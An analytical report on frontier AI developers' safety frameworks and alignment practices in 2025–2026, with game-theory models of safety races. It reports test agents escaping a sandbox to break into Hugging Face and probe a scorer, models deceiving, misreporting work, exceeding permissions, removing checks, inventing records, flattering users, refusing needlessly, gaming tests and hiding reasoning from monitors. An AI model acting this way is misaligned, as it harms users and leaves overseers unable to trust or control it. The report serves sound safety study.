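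Not all twelve frameworks are sets of if-then rules. METR checked each document for nine elements. All twelve included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updates, and eleven covered the security of weights. Only nine had capability thresholds, and eight said when the company would halt development. Comparing METR's lists shows that six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. Cohere had neither a capability threshold nor any condition for halting. Its framework dealt largely with harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

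By the previous section's standard, publishing a framework had become common among leading Western developers by the end of 2025, but fewer had promised to stop. METR's count also predates Anthropic's rewrite. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, so any growth in the number since then is weaker evidence of what companies would do voluntarily.

### ASL-3: safeguards ready in time

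Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more dangerous models. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025, the clearest case so far of a developer applying a rule it had written in advance.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covered the risk that a person or small group with basic technical training would use a model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards as a precaution when models had clearly approached a threshold but it was still uncertain whether they had passed it.

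The company had been preparing these safeguards for some time. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse:

- Controls on access would decide which customers could have looser restrictions, after checks on who they were and what they wanted to do.
- Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to spot dangerous content, would read each request and each answer as the main model wrote it.
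- Slower monitoring would follow. A cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff would look for new jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) and patch them quickly.

Anthropic's security plans were just as concrete. More than one person would have to authorise access to the model weights, and that access would be temporary. Anthropic would also plant fake weights on its systems to catch intruders.

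The safeguards were ready, so the case did not test whether Anthropic would hold back a model without them. It is better evidence that a published rule can make a company prepare than that it can make a company stop. Anthropic says that the policy pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, that the cost was reasonable, and that some other companies then introduced similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons. These are a company's judgments on its own policy, but outsiders can at least try to break the classifiers.

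On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to the security standard. The threats the standard covered had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and they now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and few companies could promise to defeat such people. Still, if a developer can narrow a standard just as it falls due, the standard is easier to meet than the original text implied.

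### GPT-6 Astra: a threshold without a standard

OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026. A model reaches its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI worries that a single attacker with such a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by breaking into military or industrial systems.

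On 7 August, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' internal tests that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named the model as OpenAI's first at the Critical cyber level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

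OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing an inconvenient finding about a model that was not yet on sale. It did so within a day, because it had doubts, and did not wait for proof.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its stopping rule, which required it to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, but the Critical finding may not have been the only reason, because the company was also dealing with a serious security incident that summer. The 2025 framework also didn't describe a Critical standard, so OpenAI had to set one itself and could resume development once it had done so.

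Anthropic had described its ASL-3 safeguards months before it needed them, so readers could compare the plan with what the company later said it had done. OpenAI, by contrast, had set the threshold in advance but left the required safeguards for later. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the formal designation, and the release was already close. OpenAI therefore had to decide what counted as safe enough under the pressure that an if-then commitment is supposed to remove. It may have decided well, but outsiders could not tell from its published rule.

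### When tests cannot settle the question

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they knew whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. This uncertainty, which Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", has become normal and is the main technical weakness of if-then rules.

Testing for biological risk is one way a developer gets into this zone. Quick tests, such as questions about laboratory methods, work well on weak models, because a model that fails them is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. It can no longer use the results to argue that the risk is low, but they don't establish that the risk is high either, since guiding a novice through a procedure in a laboratory is much harder than answering questions about it.

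The obvious next step is to test novices in a laboratory. Anthropic supported one extensive trial of this kind, which it does not name, and found the results ambiguous. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues shows why that can happen. It compared novices who had help from mid-2025 AI models with novices who had only the internet, 153 people in all. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

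If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people succeeding in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial cannot show that AI made novices worse, or even that it made no difference. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the success rate more often than not. However, about 95% of the people who had a model failed, which is evidence against the idea that models of that period could get most beginners through the work. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 at around the same time, so its safeguards may well have been in place before the danger existed, which is a respectable outcome for a precaution.

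A larger trial would reduce the statistical problem but not the delay. Anthropic points out that by the time such a study ends, developers have released more powerful models. No one has published a comparable result for 2026 models, so the best evidence on novices comes from systems several generations old.

Thresholds for automated research have been just as contentious, although they should be easier to check because a company can observe its own progress. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its research threshold, but said that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". By autumn the dispute was over whether the company had reached the revised threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

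The estimate of 1.9 that The Indian Express reported from METR's study could not settle the argument, because the threshold of 2 sits well inside its margin of error. Readers drew different conclusions from the same period of work:

- In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.
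- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study.
- Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it told them that it had met it, judging by what it expected from future models rather than by what it had observed in current ones.
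- In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that this particular model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner argues that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns the company's overall direction and the other a single model. The policy's wording supports this. Anthropic wrote that it would count a doubling that it "observe[s] or expect[s]", and it can expect a doubling long before it measures one. This lets the company act early, which is sensible when progress is fast, but it also makes the date the threshold counts as crossed depend on when Anthropic's managers change their forecast. Outsiders can dispute that forecast but cannot show that it is wrong until later.

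The date matters because once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it. METR had already reviewed the relevant part of the August report, so the dispute changed little this time. A less willing developer could go without the review during several months of honest uncertainty about whether its model had crossed the threshold.

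Developers have tried to make their rules less dependent on a single threshold. Google's tracked levels bring in some safeguards at a lower level of danger, although Google then has to test for those levels too. Anthropic went further in 2026. It now recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are safe, rather than adopt a fixed package of safeguards for each level. This suits a field in which nobody can specify the right tests in advance, but Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but at present its own executives do.

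The simplest response to ambiguous test results is to treat "we cannot rule it out" as "yes", as Anthropic did in 2025 and OpenAI did in August 2026. This was practical for ASL-3 because the safeguards were mostly filters and security work that Anthropic could add while continuing to sell the model. It is a much greater burden when the rule is to halt development. Tests that cannot rule out danger in this year's model are unlikely to rule it out in next year's stronger one, so a developer that applied the precaution consistently would stop often and for long periods. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty was enough to justify safeguards on its own models but did little to persuade others, including rivals and governments, to act as well.

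## Alignment practices that developers share

Alignment practices deal with how a model uses its abilities, and developers have made fewer formal promises about them than about capability thresholds, which deal with what a model can do. Five practices have at least some following: publishing a description of how a model should behave, reporting alignment tests in system cards, testing each other's models, keeping a model's written reasoning readable, and holding back a model that behaves badly in tests. None is as firmly established as the system card itself, though reporting alignment tests comes closest to being a norm. Holding back a badly behaved model would probably protect the public most, but it is rare and expensive.

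### Published descriptions of good behaviour

A developer needs a written description of the behaviour it wants, at least so that everyone who grades a model's answers rewards the same things. Publishing the description lets outsiders tell a fault from a deliberate choice. When a model refuses a request, for example, they can check whether its developer intended the refusal.

Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which CNA listed as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to intent, which means a model should work out what users, developers and OpenAI want rather than simply follow their words literally. OpenAI's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is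 that models increasingly face situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example of what can go wrong. A user told one of the company's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

The five values often conflict, so the Spec also ranks instructions. Users and outside developers cannot override its "root" principles. Users can explicitly override others, and context alone can override the weakest, which are defaults. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. In March 2026, it argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would mean settling moral questions for a great many people.

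Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the spec's rules of action with the Claude constitution, which emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. He welcomes a new section that requires models to support human attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down. He regrets that controlling side effects is no longer a root principle, so users can now override it. His main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This matters for norms as well as for training, because critics can catch a company breaking its rule only where the rule is clear.

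Publishing such a document is not yet an industry norm. Anthropic and OpenAI do it in detail, but Google, Meta and xAI have no counterpart that is as well known. Developers also face few consequences when their models fall short of what they publish. OpenAI admitted on the day it published the new Spec that its current models did not fully reflect it. A new description will naturally run ahead of existing models, but the admission also means that OpenAI does not regard every mismatch as a breach.

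### Alignment tests in system cards

System cards give readers some idea of how large the mismatch is. In its cards for GPT-6.2, OpenAI describes tests of whether its models:

- get around explicit prohibitions or attack systems outside their task;
- conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stopped them from finishing;
- take destructive actions, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions;
- carry out unauthorised requests from other agents;
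- break the principles of the Model Spec.

OpenAI often writes tests like these after finding a fault, so the list partly reflects past problems. To find new faults, the company monitors how models behave in training and in its staff's own work. It also uses auditor agents, AI systems that keep changing a task or its surroundings to see whether a model will misbehave. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

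Anthropic works in a similar way and introduced its own auditing agent in the system card for Claude 4. In October 2025 it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate assessment of whether its released models might act against human interests. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released a review by METR alongside the report.

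Other companies report different things. xAI's cards cover worrying tendencies, as described in the section on norms. Google's Gemini reports assess content safety and advanced capabilities separately, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Content safety mostly concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a different question from whether an agent stays within its permissions on harmless ones.

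Leading American developers therefore have reason to expect some alignment results from one another, and a card from Anthropic or OpenAI that omitted them would attract complaints. They have no such expectation about any particular test, so a developer can satisfy its peers more easily with a weak test than with none. Kumari notes that companies still do much of the testing in-house, and that Anthropic itself published a paper in November 2026 criticising common methods. The paper argued that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

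### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Testing by a competitor removes one obvious problem with in-house tests, where developers design the tests for their own models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind.

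Anthropic described the methods for its half of the exercise more fully than OpenAI did. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) compares four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external filters so that the tests would measure the models themselves. A version of Claude played the users and invented unusual situations, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was judging. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

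No model from either company was "egregiously misaligned", but all of them did something worrying:

- **Misuse.** GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests when their instructions encouraged it. In one simulation GPT-4.1 recommended leveraged funds and cryptocurrency to a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income, and calculated how much this would raise the adviser's fees. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious still.
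- **Sycophancy.** Every model except o3 had some trouble with excessive agreement and praise. The worst cases developed gradually. A model would at first question a user's apparent delusions and suggest getting help, then begin to encourage them a few turns later.
- **Unrequested whistleblowing.** All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. In an invented drought, GPT-4.1 was running a city's water supply and emailed journalists to expose how executives favoured luxury hotels over slums.
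- **Needless refusals.** The judge gave o3 high scores for these in about 4% of the extreme scenarios, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. This finding is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent a result that flatters its rival. The more precise comparisons are less credible because Claude wrote and judged the scenarios and Anthropic knew its own models better. Bowman and colleagues also warn that the absolute scores mean nothing because the choice of prompts was fairly arbitrary. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

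The exercise could not affect either company's decision to release these models, because they were already on sale. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. A useful norm would have to bring rivals in earlier, when a developer has more to hide and more to lose. A pilot between two companies falls well short of that, and no developer has faced noticeable consequences for staying out.

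### Keeping written reasoning readable

A reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, can reveal things that its final answer hides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI calls this property monitorability.

Training a model to produce better-looking written reasoning can stop that reasoning from revealing misbehaviour. Suppose a company penalises a model in training whenever its reasoning contains a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan. Training rewards both equally, and the company can no longer tell them apart by reading the reasoning. Developers therefore reward or penalise what the model does, and read its reasoning without grading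 it. This takes some restraint, because they have to leave troubling passages in place even when a little more training would remove them.

Leaving a model's reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it monitorable. GPT-6 Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised task, but its reasoning was harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has found that monitoring generally gets harder as models become more capable.

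OpenAI now measures monitorability during training and before deployment. It is much harder to establish whether most developers avoid training against their models' reasoning, because outsiders do not see how a company rewards its models. Even in the 2025 exercise, Anthropic could not use tests that depended on the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models. A developer could abandon the practice without consequence because outsiders would not know. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November 2026, is to check whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards and whether their reasoning would reveal it.

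InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared capability limits for OpenAI and its rivals. A company would have to meet criteria focused on monitorability before taking a model past the first limit. The proposal is an attempt to create the mutual expectations that the practice lacks. It is too early to know whether other developers will accept it.

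### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for much of the AI industry. They were still trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A METR investigation published in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

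The incident was a failure of alignment in the narrow sense, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had given them but ignored the limits on how to pursue it. Reinforcement learning rewards success, and agents can seek it by breaking into a place where they might learn how the scoring works. The number of agents involved was also a warning, because testing a single agent would not show how readily agents join one another in forbidden behavior.

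The July incident happened before release, so a rule that a model must behave well before customers can use it would have come too late. OpenAI therefore moved its requirements earlier. In September, it said it had strengthened its alignment training and thresholds during a two-week pause in some training. According to GPT-6 Astra's safety overview, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. OpenAI also tightened containment and monitoring, having admitted that it had underestimated the model involved in the incident and had not been monitoring it.

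*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these to become full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI models are currently too unpredictable for the same rigour. By November, the company required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release.

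*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AISI, similarly observed that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several existing practices. The institute wants to work out better practices with developers rather than impose them. OpenAI's new requirements therefore remain one company's rules, although other developers have good reason to study them.

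### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

OpenAI had made alignment a condition of going ahead long before 2026, but only vaguely. Its original Preparedness Framework addressed misalignment in one sentence, which called for dependable evidence that a highly dangerous model would not start dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the company for never explaining how it would determine this or how sure it had to be. The 2025 version listed kinds of evidence that might be enough, including how past models had behaved.

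The condition led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less supervision. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference.

Internal tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra found two main faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised task without asking, in some cases by turning to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

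Part of the difficulty was that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in a way customers would like. OpenAI had been trying to fix "model laziness", in which an agent stops before finishing the job. An agent that gives up less easily is also more likely to push past an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. Jain told the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the right balance was hard to find.

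OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public example of alignment results stopping a release. The company gave up a launch that was only weeks away, over behaviour that might have embarrassed customers more often than it endangered them. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the Journal's report did not identify them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a rule it had set beforehand or made a judgment at the time, because they don't know the tests or the pass mark. Shelving one version was also much easier than going without a flagship, since the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and by December it had published system cards for GPT-6.2.

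That autumn, developers also did not agree on what should trigger such restraint. Free Press Journal called the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Anthropic later delayed pre-training by six weeks, but said its decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom. One prominent case could start a norm, but it does not yet give other developers much reason to expect trouble if they release a model with the same faults.

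### Which practices pay for themselves

Customers pay for some alignment work without thinking of it as safety. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants the agent to leave files unrelated to the task alone and to report when it has failed. Testing for destructive actions and false reports is therefore ordinary quality control, and a developer that neglected it would lose sales. Publishing a description of a model's intended behaviour takes little extra work, because the company has to write most of it anyway, and the description helps firms that build products on the model.

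Developers can also benefit from testing each other's models. Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's findings, and that examining OpenAI's models had helped Anthropic improve its tools. VentureBeat pointed out that such results could help businesses choose between models. The main drawback is the risk of embarrassment, which both companies accepted at the same time.

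The commercial case for good behaviour weakens when it makes a product less useful. Customers notice a refusal or an unfinished task at once, but may never notice that an agent exceeded its authority to finish one. A developer that trains its agents to stop and ask will look worse in a quick comparison than a rival whose agents carry on. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were bad for customers, but some of the persistence that caused them was also a selling point.

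Monitorability is even harder to sell, since customers rarely read a model's full reasoning. If a model could think faster or better in a form that people cannot follow, a developer that allowed it would gain an advantage over one that refused. The burden of monitoring is easier to measure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed, and that the company had made it compulsory for its most capable training runs. A competitor without such a system could use that computing power to train a better model.

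Delay is probably the largest disadvantage for the developer that moves first. OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has since said that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The claim is plausible, although companies have an interest in advertising their sacrifices. OpenAI's November account also acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

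### Models that only look aligned

A model can pass an alignment test because it has the tendencies its developer wants, or because training has taught it what tests reward. Shared practices could make the second case more common. Once every developer has to publish good scores before it can sell a model, each will keep adjusting its models until they score well. The industry might then converge on models that do very well on tests, whether or not they have the tendencies developers want.

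This worry has some basis. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting invented data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that look planted. Some tests are also easy to recognize. In the drought scenario from 2025, the simulation gave GPT-4.1 a file of press contacts just after the auditor had considered alerting the public. Bowman and colleagues themselves call this "somewhat gratuitous".

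A recent OpenAI study looked at models that often engage in metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about what a test is designed to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better in tests. Test scores were thus a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave. But models with better scores also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

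That supports OpenAI's use of its tests to compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous version, which did better. It gives less support to a claim that a new model is safe enough in absolute terms. OpenAI was also studying its own models, and warnings are common enough that researchers can count how often a model heeds them. Sabotage by a model that waits for a rare opportunity would hardly show up in such data. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* goes further and says that testing a model's behaviour cannot provide sufficient evidence of alignment.

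GPT-6 Astra shows why the dispute is hard to settle with scores alone. Its better results and less readable reasoning could mean that it had become better behaved and terser, or that it had become better at leaving things out. More tests of the same kind would not separate these explanations, so developers need evidence that the model was not trained to produce. Sources include ungraded reasoning and a rival's private tests, which a developer cannot easily train towards because it does not have them.

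For this reason it would be a mistake for developers to standardise on one set of alignment tests, even though that would make models easier to compare. Publishing tests has a similar drawback. Anthropic has released several of its own so that others can use and criticise them, but anyone can also train a model to pass a published test. Developers could share older tests and their general methods while keeping some new tests private to use on each other's models.

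OpenAI has also tried to address the problem in the Model Spec. One of its root principles requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. If training made models follow this principle reliably, it would matter much less whether they could recognise tests. But OpenAI would have to test whether they followed it, and the results might be unreliable if the models recognised those tests.

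Developers can act sensibly on imperfect tests if they treat good and bad results differently. If a bad score is a false alarm, as OpenAI's study suggests it may be, the developer loses some weeks of sales. A wrongly good score exposes customers and bystanders to harm, as Hugging Face discovered when OpenAI misjudged what its agents would do. Developers can therefore reasonably stop a release because of a bad result alone, but seek evidence beyond a good result before going ahead.

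## Why one developer's caution might spread, and why it might not

A developer that holds back a model after a bad test result loses sales, and it loses more if its rivals keep selling, so its decision may depend on what it expects them to do. Game theory, the study of such interdependent choices, helps show when one company's caution gives others a reason to be careful and when it only gives them a chance to take its customers.

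### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to be careful or fast. A careful developer tests its model fully and delays release if the results are bad, while a fast one releases straight away. The table shows how well each would do, using made-up numbers where higher is better.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
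| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by going fast whether B is careful (4 against 3) or fast (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they would each have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer is reckless.

Now suppose that a norm penalizes a developer for going fast while its rival is careful. The penalty, *p*, could come from customers, insurers, investors or staff, and it reduces the fast developer's payoff from 4 to 4 − *p*. If *p* is more than 1, a developer does better by staying careful and getting 3, so neither wants to abandon caution while the other keeps to it. But if both are fast, neither wants to become careful alone, because its payoff would still fall from 2 to 1. The two companies could therefore settle into either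 pattern under the same norm.

A's choice depends on the probability, *q*, that B will be careful. On average:

- being careful yields 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*;
- going fast yields (4 − *p*)*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + (2 − *p*)*q*.

A does better by being careful when *pq* is greater than 1, that is, when *q* is above 1/*p*. If *p* is 2, A should be careful only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. If *p* is 4, any probability above one in four is enough. A larger penalty for breaking the norm can make caution worthwhile even when A is less confident that B will be careful.

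Nobody incurs *p* when everybody is fast. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI could hardly criticise Google's late model card after taking just as long over a report of its own. A fine that applied regardless of what rivals did would be more powerful. If it were above 1, a developer would do better to be cautious even against a fast rival, and everybody being fast would no longer be a stable outcome.

Trust is harder to sustain among many companies. Suppose A has four rivals, each with an 80% chance of being careful, and one fast company is enough to undo the benefit of the others' caution. If the four decide independently, the chance that all of them are careful is only 41% (0.8⁴). That is high enough to justify caution by A if *p* is 4, but not if *p* is 2.

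### Close races, hostile rivals and trust

Developers can also vary in how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how safe to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

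In one case, skill also varies between 0 and 1, and no team knows its own skill or any other team's. Each team's best level of safety is then 1 divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. These percentages illustrate how strongly the number of competitors and their hostility can affect the risk, but they are not forecasts.

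Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know their own skill, and it is just as high if they know each other's. Teams that know they are weak take bigger risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

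This seems to count against transparency, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, recommended in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) as a way to build trust. But they meant information about a company's intentions and conduct, which helps rivals judge whether it will be careful, whereas Armstrong and colleagues meant information about how capable each team is. A system card contains both, since it describes a model's safeguards and reports scores that rivals can use to see how far behind they are.

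Askell and colleagues identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a number in the two-developer game:

- **High trust:** each developer thinks the other is likely to be careful (a higher *q*).
- **Shared upside:** both gain more from joint caution (more than 3).
- **Low exposure:** a developer loses less if it is careful alone (more than 1).
- **Low advantage:** a developer gains less by going fast alone (less than 4). The cost *p* works here.
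- **Shared downside:** joint haste is worse for both (less than 2).

Punishing fast developers is therefore only one way to encourage caution. If *p* is 2 and customers raise a lone careful developer's payoff from 1 to 1.5, the necessary *q* falls from one half to one third. Raising *p* from 2 to 3 instead would have the same effect.

The game may be too pessimistic. It assumes that being first is valuable, but Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can benefit from the leader's research and learn from how the market responds. They also stress that people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit, and that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. Real developers also compete again with every new model. A company that goes fast today may face fast rivals next time, so it has more reason to be careful than in a game played once.

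Repeated interaction does less to encourage cooperation when progress is rapid, because a company that could pull far ahead within a few months would have less to fear from rivals' later retaliation. METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore a bad sign for cooperation. The narrow gaps between frontier companies also make cooperation harder, because saving a little time can change who leads.

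### The case for a race to the top

In a race to the top, developers copy and outdo each other's safety practices. A company that wants to start one has to be careful before it knows that others will follow. In the game, it gets only 1 until they do, so it needs either a strong belief that they will or some other reason to accept the loss. The strategy depends on five claims:

1. Others can see the good practice.
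2. The practice costs little or earns the developer something.
3. Rivals copy it.
4. They copy its substance as well as its appearance.
5. The companies that matter are among those that copy it.

Rivals can read a company's safety framework, and researchers can try to break its filters, but neither can see how the company rewards its models in training or how well it protects their weights. Private testing has little effect on other developers because they cannot see it either. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) cited an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek had run such evaluations internally. Chinese companies did not announce their findings, so any restraint that followed gave rivals nothing to copy and no reason to trust DeepSeek more. Most customers also cannot judge the safety of a complex model for themselves, and they won't pay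 extra for a difference they cannot detect.

The cost of precautions varies widely. Anthropic found its ASL-3 safeguards affordable, but warned in February 2026 that this might not remain true at higher levels, where strong protection could prove impossible without collective action. OpenAI's monitoring system already adds about a fifth to its computing needs. Delay can be more expensive still, because the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead. The race to the top therefore works best when precautions are cheap, but the most capable models may need expensive ones.

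### What rivals copied from Anthropic

When Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and lead rivals to adopt similar policies. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped governments would help to coordinate safeguards by the time these became too demanding for one company.

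In its February 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged that the first two had largely happened, and that the same principles had helped inform early rules in California, New York and the European Union. It saw only a little of the agreement about risk that it had hoped for. The US federal government had not acted, because American policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Anthropic is assessing itself here, but it admits enough failure to be fairly believable. It also published the assessment while loosening its promise to pause, so it had a reason to emphasise how little governments and rivals had done. Its claim to have influenced rivals is less certain than the rest, since OpenAI and Google might have written frameworks anyway, but Anthropic's example probably made them act sooner.

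The results fit the game reasonably well. Rivals copied a document and some filters, which cost them little. When Anthropic's models approached a threshold, it took expensive measures that rivals did not adopt, and its uncertain test results gave them an easy reason not to.

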